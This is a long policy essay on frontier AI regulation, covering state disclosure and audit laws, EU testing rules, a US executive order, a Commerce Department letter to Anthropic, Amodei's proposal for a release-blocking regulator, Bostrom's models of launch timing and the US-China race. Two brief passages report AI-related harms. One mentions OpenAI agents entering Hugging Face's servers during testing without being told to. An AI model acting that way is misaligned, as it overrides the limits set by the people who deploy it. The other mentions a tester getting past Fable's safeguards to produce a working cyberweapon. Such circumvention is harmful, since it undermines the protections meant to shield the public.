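Whistleblower rules help when a company would rather not report. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who complained. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or handle the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's lawmakers removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity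 because the protection costs so little.

### Third-party audits

SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, makes Illinois the first state to require large frontier developers to pay for an outside audit every year. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes him on "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth". The first audits are due from January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law also sets standards for auditors' competence and requires conflict-of-interest screening and publication.

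*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. A company with a weak safety plan could pass by following it exactly. The audit makes it harder to lie about following the plan, but a failed audit only exposes the company to fines and embarrassment and does not take the model off the market.

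Legislators have struggled to keep audit requirements in their bills. New York's first version of RAISE required third-party evaluation, but the requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. California's senators added a similar clause to SB 53 in July 2025, but the final text two months later omitted it. Bores wanted to make such audits mandatory.

### Liability for harm

Liability does not require inspectors, but the state frontier laws add very little to it. Illinois gives victims no right to sue under SB 315, and in California only the attorney general can seek the new penalties, though people can still bring claims under older law.

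Senate negotiators want to require more of developers. According to Stan, the duty of care in their draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The text was still unpublished in mid-September, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach.

Liability cannot stop a release, but it can lead a company's board or insurer to decide that the release is not worth the risk. It works worst for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Once the possible damage exceeds the company's whole value, its owners would lose no more from a disaster ten times worse. For such harms, advocates of oversight tend to want someone to examine the model before it is released.

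### Testing before release

The European Union already requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models. Its AI Act sets documentation and copyright rules for general-purpose models trained with at least about 10²³ operations. At 10²⁵, a tenth of California's threshold, developers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European AI Office can apply these requirements to a smaller model if it considers the model dangerous enough, which addresses the weakness Newsom saw in SB 1047. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more above Europe's, according to CSIS. These counts are based on estimates because developers seldom publish how much computation they used for training.

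The EU AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice, which gives more detail on how to comply, agree to bring in outside evaluators unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model resembles one already considered safe. Industry complained that this went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Developers don't need a certificate to release a model, but Article 93 of the act allows the European Commission to ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

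President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but it also directs security agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them.

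All of this is voluntary, and under one clause nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. Even so, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* recounts that the government had considered a longer window, which industry representatives opposed because it would slow product releases.

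The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several of the scheme's obvious weaknesses: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the danger. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus would get no special attention.

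Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would require developers to give testers access to their models. But King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that developers would not need approval before release or have to fix what the testers found. The NSA's director would only send them guidance. Compulsory testing is therefore a separate demand from a government veto, although people on both sides often talk as if testing included a veto.

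### The power to block a release

On June 12, ten days after the Trump administration signed an order that disclaimed any licensing scheme, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off every foreign national from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone (Reuters, *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026).

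Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department most likely relied on export controls, which let it impose a licence requirement by letter without notice or public comment. No administration had used them to control access to an AI model before. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed this, saying the tester had found a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. In a statement quoted by LBC (2026), it said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

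Both sides wanted a quick settlement. Rozenshtein's larger complaint is that the letter applied no known standard and went to a company the Pentagon had already blacklisted. He argues that if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to specify in law when and how it can do so.

The episode shows that the government already has something like a blocking power, with fewer limits than most safety advocates would put on it. This weakens the common objection that a blocking power would give the government a coercive power it lacks. The Senate draft would at least let a company challenge a decision in federal court. In September its drafters were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

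### Amodei's proposal

A few days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a blocking power governed by rules. He also explains there why he had not asked earlier. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was clear that AI might one day help make biological weapons, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have targeted the wrong things. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, which left out larger risks while requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. For this reason he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 and instead supported disclosure laws, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

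Amodei changed his view after Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. He takes this as proof that the dangers have arrived and that disclosure is no longer enough. He compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed. He would regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

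Every model above a certain level of computing power would undergo testing by a qualified third party in four areas:

- cyberattack
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could speed up any of the other three

The government could block or reverse a release if the assessment showed an unacceptable risk. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to guard their model weights and report incidents promptly. The blocking power would cover only the four risks, and Amodei wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

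Anthropic (2026) set out that protection in a policy framework accompanying the essay. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and never on its own opinion of a model. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could get fast judicial review. The June letter would not have met most of these conditions.

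The framework is milder than the aviation comparison suggests. An aircraft maker needs approval before a new type carries passengers, but AI developers would not have to wait for an evaluator's verdict before releasing a model. They would "regularly" engage an evaluator to review their latest six-monthly risk report. If the agency finds a violation, it can fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixes the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests that governments could begin with a lighter version. The framework's 15-day deadline for incident reports is longer than New York's.

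The limits on the agency also have a weakness. If officials may act only on what the developer or its evaluator has found, it matters a great deal who picks the evaluator. Anthropic recognizes that companies might shop for a lenient one, and proposes that agencies rate evaluators and assign them at random in high-stakes cases.

OpenAI had published a plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's evaluator cannot block a release and calls Anthropic's approach "a sharply different answer". Both companies are asking for oversight, but only Anthropic is asking for an overseer with the power to block a release.

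In the same essay, Amodei argues that drug regulators should move faster. A drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European system, partly because regulators assume that most candidates fail or are unsafe. He expects AI to produce better candidates, and so many more of them that they would overwhelm the agencies. He asks regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI toxicity predictions in place of some animal tests, or simulated control groups in place of some patients. They could then adopt each method as soon as it works.

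He wants more scrutiny for AI and less for some of the things AI will help invent, because frontier models bring unfamiliar dangers quickly, whereas AI may make drugs more predictable than existing rules allow for. These positions are consistent, though the claim about drugs is a forecast. But drug regulation is also one of his three models for regulating AI, which is awkward because an AI testing agency could become the kind of slow, suspicious body he complains about in medicine. Crawford had the same fear about review boards. Restricting the agency to four risks helps, but neither document sets a deadline for completing an evaluation.

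### Regulating use instead of development

Many safety advocates could agree with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that the choice between innovation and safety is false, as the firm argues in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. The firm disagrees with them about whom to regulate. Its *How Should AI Be Regulated* argues that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law should be enforced against anyone who uses AI to break it, and that new laws should wait for evidence of "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to what people could do without it.

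a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* calls regulating development "a bank shot", after the billiards stroke that bounces off a cushion on its way to the target. To stop fraud, the firm reasons, a government should prosecute fraudsters, and not ask everyone who builds a tool to assess whether a fraudster might use it. It adds that audits and impact assessments take money and time that startups lack and large companies have. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* makes the same point about competition.

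This design would cover scammers who clone voices, lenders whose software discriminates, and anyone who uses an AI agent to hack a hospital. It applies to models of any size, including small specialised systems and open models that people have already downloaded, which SB 53 mostly does not cover. Executive Order 14409 includes part of this design, as it instructs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

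Punishing only those who misuse a model would come too late to prevent some harms. A terrorist who plans to die in the attack does not fear prosecution, and a hacker in a country that will not extradite has little reason to. This approach also depends on finding a person who misused the model, and nobody seems to have told the agents at OpenAI to enter Hugging Face's servers. A defender could reasonably reply that OpenAI was the user and should answer for the damage, but that means holding a developer responsible for what happens in its own tests, before any customer has the model. Officials would also learn what a model can do only after somebody had done it.

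The argument about startups is much weaker against laws whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue than against a rule that covers everyone. Startups could still suffer indirectly if large developers became more reluctant to share open models, as the AI Alliance feared. The cost of oversight is an empirical question, and Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, thinks it can be kept low. He proposes adding procedural safeguards to existing law, and he criticises both sweeping regulation and doing nothing.

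### One federal law or many state laws

Andreessen Horowitz also wants Congress to override state AI laws (preemption). Its *Who Regulates AI* argues that Congress governs interstate commerce, and that a single large state could otherwise set the rules for the whole country. Three states have together done something similar. DWT concludes that the laws in California, New York and Illinois have created a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork" in the same three laws. The laws' definitions match closely, but their deadlines and audit requirements do not. A company that met the strictest version of each duty would satisfy most of what all three require.

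The Trump administration has tried to get rid of state AI laws. After Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on them, a December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge them in court. Members of both parties have resisted. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reports that nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter against curtailing their laws, and that a South Carolina Republican wrote it.

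In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed taking away states' power to regulate AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

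Federal preemption of state AI laws can weaken or strengthen oversight. If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, Illinois's audit requirement would disappear before the first audit. If it passed the Senate draft with a real blocking power, developers would face stricter rules than any state has enacted. Anthropic would accept preemption only by a federal law at least as strict as its own strongest proposals, and would still preserve state liability claims. Illinois will let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own if that standard includes audits as rigorous as those in SB 315.

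### Which objections reach which demands

"Pro-oversight" can therefore describe both someone who wants a form on a website and someone who wants an official to be able to keep a model off the market. The best objections to one position often don't apply to the other. Fear of political abuse is a serious reason to distrust a power to block releases, especially after the June letter, but no official can use SB 53 to punish a company by taking its product away. The complaint that regulators approve things too slowly applies to the proposal in Amodei's essay but not to Warner's bill, which would let a developer release a model however badly it did on the test.

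Safety advocates can make the reverse mistake of assuming that because one safety rule is cheap, stricter ones will be too. If publishing a safety plan costs almost nothing, that is a good argument for publishing safety plans, but it isn't evidence of what an aviation-style regulator would cost. Critics can dispute Newsom's decision to veto SB 1047 or his decision to sign SB 53 a year later, but the two are consistent because the bills imposed different requirements.

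## Whether it is a contradiction to support AI and demand limits

The claim that nobody can support AI and also demand safety oversight rests on a short argument:

1. To support a technology is to want its benefits as soon as possible.
2. Safety oversight delays those benefits.
3. Therefore, whoever demands safety oversight does not support the technology.

Few people state the argument this bluntly, though Andreessen's claim that any slowing of AI leads to deaths comes close. The first premise sounds harmless because "as soon as possible" is ambiguous. Passengers who want to reach Chicago as soon as possible still want the pilot to check the engines, because they mean as soon as the airline can get them there safely. Most enthusiasts would accept the premise in that sense, and it gives them no reason to object to a useful test. The premise does rule out testing if the phrase means "at any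 risk", but hardly anyone wants AI on those terms.

The second premise, that oversight slows AI, holds for only some kinds of oversight. A duty to report accidents applies only after release, and developers can run some tests while they prepare a launch. How much actual rules have slowed AI has to be measured. Oversight might even bring benefits sooner. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's two best models stayed in force from June 12 until June 30, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech. A published test with a known pass mark might have settled that dispute before the models went on sale.

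Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. People often delay one thing they want for the sake of another. A patient who postpones heart surgery until a better surgeon is free still wants the operation.

### Goals, speeds and products

Someone can support a technology's purpose without supporting the speed of its development or a particular product. People who see a contradiction in supporting AI and demanding limits treat these kinds of support as the same. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the plane in March 2019, and American regulators did not let it fly again until November 2020. Passengers who supported the grounding had not turned against flying, and many of them took other planes.

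In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress passed a stricter drug law two years later. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes the subsequent complaint that the law had created a "drug lag" by keeping useful treatments from patients in the name of safety. Both sides want medicines but disagree about how much evidence a new one needs. Someone can want regulators to require less evidence for cancer drugs and more for sleeping pills without being partly opposed to medicine. Amodei similarly wants tougher tests of AI models and faster approval of drugs.

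However, the distinction between a goal and a product can hide insincerity. A person who praises AI's promise but finds a new objection to every actual model supports AI only in the abstract. It is fair to ask them which test result would satisfy them. If no possible result would, they oppose frontier models and should say so. It is equally fair to ask accelerationists which result would persuade them to hold a model back.

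### Where aircraft and drugs are poor guides

People can support both a technology and its inspection, as they do with aviation and medicine, but these examples do not establish that inspection would work as well for AI.

A drug stays the same while researchers test it, but AI companies keep replacing their models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and that its latest model by December 1 was K3.1 Pro. If a model had to pass a trial as long as a drug's, most of its users would have abandoned it by the time it was approved. A frontier model also has more uses than any drug, so a delay may hold up not only one group, as a late heart drug harms heart patients, but everyone who would have used the model, including people who develop heart drugs.

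Tests of AI are also less certain than aircraft inspections, where inspectors know roughly how a wing can fail. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues object that certification schemes modelled on aviation, nuclear power and medicine assume officials can specify and contain the risks in advance, which is hard when systems adapt and interact. They call the habit of fitting AI into older categories an "analogy trap". They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of power in society, alongside people, states and companies. That may help with questions about who holds power, but it gives little guidance on whether to release a particular model.

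Engineers can fix the next plane after a crash, but an AI disaster might be impossible to reverse. That is a reason to check AI systems more before release, though the rapid turnover of systems makes checks more expensive and unreliable tests make them less informative. Neither advocates of oversight who compare AI to aeroplanes nor critics who point out the differences can settle the matter that way.

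### What a delay costs

The most serious argument against testing is that people die while they wait for the benefits. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) extends this argument to future people, reasoning that if humanity could one day settle other galaxies, each second of delay would lose trillions of potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety should come before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of a permanent disaster such as extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

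The argument for haste is stronger if only people alive today count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this assumption and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a superintelligence under human control could cure ageing and extend this to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy whenever

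(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. That astonishing figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same sum would tolerate a risk of at most one third. The sum also offers only two choices, to launch now or never.

His next model lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. The best waiting time, in years, is

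*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the launch were today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ (1 in 40) and *m*₁ (1 in 1,400). If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best time to launch is now. Roughly, waiting is better as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than a person's risk of dying from ordinary causes that year.

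If the risk that a launch would kill everyone starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months. With the same rate of decline, it gives a wait of more than nine years for a starting risk of 50%, and no wait for 5%. But if the risk starts at 50% and falls by only a hundredth each year, the formula gives an immediate launch despite the 50% risk, because too many people would die during a longer wait.

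When the remaining risk is small, one percentage point of extra safety justifies a delay of only about five months in this model, compared with ten million years in the 2003 estimate. Most of the difference comes from whether future generations count. The model also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year, which would be about 200 million worldwide, but the real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. With that number, one percentage point would justify a delay of more than a year.

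Bostrom finds that the best delays are longer when he allows for people's caution, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and immediate death. Giving priority to the worst off makes the delays shorter, because people who are old or ill can't wait. He also expects safety work to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then hold it back for some months, or a few years, before full release.

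One version of the model includes safety tests. A system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten. A single pass barely distinguishes the two, but repeated failures expose a terrible system. Even these crude tests improve the expected outcome, sometimes because good results justify an earlier launch. The gain disappears if the people in charge ignore the results. So testing before release helps even in a model where launching at terrible odds can be the best choice.

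In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that the calculation in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ignores future generations and people's actual preferences. He argues that few would trade a large chance of dying in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. Though he had long admired Bostrom, he is also appalled that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom wrote in the essay's LessWrong discussion that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall. The essay also disclaims any policy recommendation.

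Consent matters because the people who decide may have different interests from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. If so, a developer can reason carefully and still choose more risk than the public would want, which is a reason for outside oversight regardless of the best launch date.

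### When a delay is worth it

Most proposed tests would hold up a model for weeks or months, and a cruder rule is enough to judge them. A delay is worthwhile when

fall in the chance of disaster × loss in the disaster > length of the delay × yearly benefit

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose AI saves a million lives a year, and testing delays all of that benefit by three months, so 250,000 people die whom AI would have saved. If the possible disaster would kill 100 million people, testing saves as many lives on average as the delay loses when it cuts the probability of disaster by 0.25 percentage points (250,000 divided by 100 million), or one chance in 400. The table changes one assumption at a time.

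| Assumption changed | Lives lost to the delay | Deaths in the disaster | Fall in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250,000 | 100 million | 0.25 points |
| Testing takes two weeks | about 38,000 | 100 million | 0.04 points |
| Testing takes a year | 1 million | 100 million | 1 point |
| AI saves 10 million lives a year | 2.5 million | 100 million | 2.5 points |
| AI would prevent all 170,000 daily deaths | 15.5 million | 100 million | 15.5 points |
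| The disaster would kill 1 million people | 250,000 | 1 million | 25 points |
| The disaster would kill 8 billion people | 250,000 | 8 billion | 0.003 points |
| The delay holds up only 2% of the benefit | 5,000 | 100 million | 0.005 points |

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mostly on the size of the disaster it might prevent. Three months of testing would be a poor way to prevent an accident that might kill a thousand people, because the delay would cause 250 times as many deaths. If the disaster is extinction, the same delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about one chance in 32,000. Even if AI would prevent every death in the world, a three-month delay would need to reduce the risk of extinction by only about 0.2 percentage points.

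A test that detects nothing doesn't reduce the probability, so it leads to 250,000 deaths and saves nobody. It could do more harm if a meaningless pass made people careless. Even a good test achieves nothing if the developer releases a failed model unchanged, which Senator Warner's testing bill would allow. False alarms also do harm, because they keep harmless models off the market longer.

In the example, testing delays all of AI's benefits, which is unrealistic. Usually a test would hold back one new model while people kept using the older ones. If the new model would add only 2% to the total benefit, the delay would lead to 5,000 deaths rather than 250,000. But testing one model doesn't make the others any safer. If a rival sells an equally dangerous model without testing it, the disaster may be almost as likely as before, so the protection from testing may shrink even more than the harm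 from delay.

Critics of testing can fairly object that an estimate of a million lives saved a year might be far too low once AI matures. If AI eventually saves ten million lives a year and is still three months behind because of testing, 2.5 million more people would die. Delays can also accumulate. If each of ten successive generations of models has to wait for the previous one to finish a three-month test, AI would fall two and a half years behind. Developers would avoid most of that delay if they could work on the next generation while testers examined the current one.

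Nobody can measure a fall of 0.25 percentage points in the chance of something that has never happened, but the rule is still useful because it shows what each side has to believe. Of two people equally enthusiastic about AI, one might put the total risk of the 100-million-death disaster below 0.25% and the other might put it at 5%. The first can't accept the three-month test on these numbers, since no test can remove more risk than exists. The second has good reason to accept the test if it would prevent even one such disaster in twenty.

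A person who demanded the delay while believing the test was useless would be in a more awkward position. Unless they had some other reason for the delay, their demand would work against their own wish to save lives with AI.

### Two stories about AI

Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project accuses officials and companies of a different contradiction. In August 2026 he argued that two stories have driven AI policy. One is that AI may escape human control and cause a catastrophe, so governments must slow it down together. The other is that the United States is racing China, so it must develop AI as fast as it can and treat safety rules as roadblocks. Mueller says the policies these stories imply are "in direct conflict" and that many of the big players "want to believe both at the same time".

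AI could be both dangerous and a source of national power, as nuclear weapons are. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons, but they signed treaties in 1963 to restrict nuclear tests and in 1972 to restrict missiles. Calls to develop AI as fast as possible and to slow it down contradict each other only if neither allows exceptions. A government can promote AI in general and still stop particular models.

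Mueller calls Executive Order 14409 "schizophrenic" for combining praise of light regulation with early government access to models. But one can object to "overly burdensome" rules and still support less burdensome ones. His better example is the letter the Commerce Department sent Anthropic ten days after the order, which he says did exactly what the order had promised not to do. Even if the letter relied on a different law, a company reading the order in early June could not have guessed that it would soon need permission to serve its foreign customers.

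Mueller also finds it hard to imagine a "more incoherent policy stance" than Anthropic's. In July, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mueller says Anthropic signed too. The letter asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such an effort would need China's cooperation, but Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips and accuses Chinese firms of copying American models.

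There is a practical tension here. States often bargain with rivals they are trying to weaken. A shortage of chips might make China more willing to make a deal, or it might convince China that talk of safety is a trick to keep it behind. Anthropic's two policies undermine each other only if China reacts in the second way.

Mueller prefers a third account, in which AI is part of a worldwide digital economy that markets keep in check, and American and Chinese companies depend on each other. This usefully corrects the picture of AI as a race between two countries. But markets do little to protect people who never bought the product, such as patients at a hospital that someone hacks with an AI agent.

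Few of the positions in this debate logically contradict each other. Nobody can consistently believe that no rule should ever delay a model and that a regulator should be able to block one, or want both superintelligence as soon as possible and a permanent ban on it. Demanding proof that a model is harmless conflicts with wanting frontier models on sale only because no developer can supply that proof or is likely to be able to soon. The remaining conflicts depend on how long a test takes, what it detects and how other people respond to it.

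### The race with China

American politicians worry most about China's response. In Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson says that if the United States halted AI development, "we will lose our edge to China". He adds that AI companies can regulate themselves and that "if they want to slow it down, they should". This undermines his warning about China, because if slowing down gives China the lead, it does so whether Congress or a company makes the decision.

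Johnson was talking about a halt to development. To show that testing would lose the race, one would have to establish several further facts: that the tests would last longer than America's lead, that China would skip similar ones, that coming first would bring a large and lasting advantage, and that the winner could control what it had built.

The size of the lead is disputed. Anthropic argued in a May paper that democracies must lead in AI and that they have a substantial advantage in computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports the paper's estimate that Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese models are still close to the frontier, which Anthropic blames partly on smuggled chips and the use of American computing power in foreign data centres. Bostrom says the leading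 developer is only a few months ahead. With that lead, a developer could spend two weeks on a test but perhaps not six months.

Testing a model before release also doesn't have to slow the developer's research, which can continue while testers examine the finished model. It doesn't keep the model from the government either, which can already ask for early access under Executive Order 14409. The developer could still lose sales to foreign competitors during testing. The race argument is much stronger against a rule that stops training, because a country that stopped alone would have no new models to test.

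Coming first may matter less than people who make the race argument assume. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes Anthropic's assumption that new abilities will spread almost immediately into uses such as military power. If armies take years to absorb a new model, a few weeks' delay for testing will rarely be decisive. The newsletter also mocks the idea of a brief, decisive window, noting that people in AI governance have been saying since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away. This objection is weaker, because AI has improved enormously since then and the joke doesn't show that the window is imaginary.

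Winning an AI race would be worth little if the winner lost control of its AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers of racing: the rival may win anyway, fear of falling behind may start a war, and both countries may lose control of the technology. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, similarly reports Chinese experts' view that no winner can escape the risks of AI. That view could be true even though China would gain if the United States believed it and slowed down alone.

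In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma. Because the danger outweighs the prize, each country would prefer that both hold back, but it will race if it expects the other to. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, depending on what each country expects.

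*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, or to pause for maximum safety. Which kind of game they face depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain success is and how bad a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe seems mild and the states are level, both race. If it seems terrible enough, both pause out of self-interest, even without trust. Between these cases, depending on the conditions, either both pause only if they trust each other, or the leader pauses while the state behind takes the risk and tries to overtake.

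As a simplified example, suppose a country has a 50% chance of winning safely if it and its rival both pause. If it races alone, its chance of winning rises to 80%, provided nothing goes wrong. But if racing also carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, its chance of a safe win is 68%. Racing therefore adds 18 percentage points to the chance of a safe win and 15 to the chance of catastrophe. If losing counts as zero, racing is the better choice only if the catastrophe would be less than 1.2 times as bad as winning would be good, which is hard to believe if the catastrophe is extinction.

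The 15% risk is an assumption drawn from expert surveys, and leaders who put the risk at 1% would race in many more cases. Two members of the team also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The choice between racing and pausing also leaves out testing. Testing takes less time than a pause, so a smaller risk of catastrophe should be enough to justify it, provided the tests work.

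China's record on AI safety offers evidence for and against the argument that America can't slow down because of China. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 that found developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of them. But she thinks this is changing. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with independent evaluations of extreme risks. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest one. Officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Thorbecke says this kind of work is "punching holes" in that argument.

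On December 2 Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, rejected American calls for a slowdown. He told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Rendall and colleagues had written in October that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Gao's remark doesn't refute that, but it gives Americans little reason to expect China to join them in a pause.

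Gao also said that regulation should concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy. He refused to slow development, but that is different from refusing to test models. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States can likewise have a security interest in AI safety without trusting China or slowing its own development. A country can test its own models without waiting for a treaty. If Chinese companies continue to commission outside tests, American companies that do the same will give up less of their lead.

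## Whether testing and accountability slow innovation

Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Three months later Lord Holmes, who had introduced an AI bill in Britain's House of Lords, told a London conference that having to choose between regulation and innovation was "complete nonsense". *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation* (Hogg, 2025) reports both remarks. Holmes added that "right-size regulation" is good for innovators, investors and consumers, which is hard to dispute because "right-size" already implies that the regulation doesn't hurt all three groups.

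Testing either slogan requires defining "innovation," because a rule can change how fast new products arrive, what kinds of products companies invent, how good those products are and which companies can afford to compete. For example, Vance and Holmes could both cite a crash-test requirement that delayed a new car by a month, made it safer and drove a small manufacturer out of business.

### Thresholds, apps and contact lenses

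French companies take on many new duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, forming a health and safety committee and appointing a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) used this threshold to measure how regulation affects innovation. If the duties put companies off growing, those just below 50 employees have less reason to invent something that would take them past it. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold, which the economists call an "innovation valley". Companies normally invent more when demand rises in their export markets, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

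Aghion and colleagues then built a model of the whole economy and estimated that the duties act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of that loss comes from companies already past a certain size, so the 5.7% estimate depends more on the model than the valley does.

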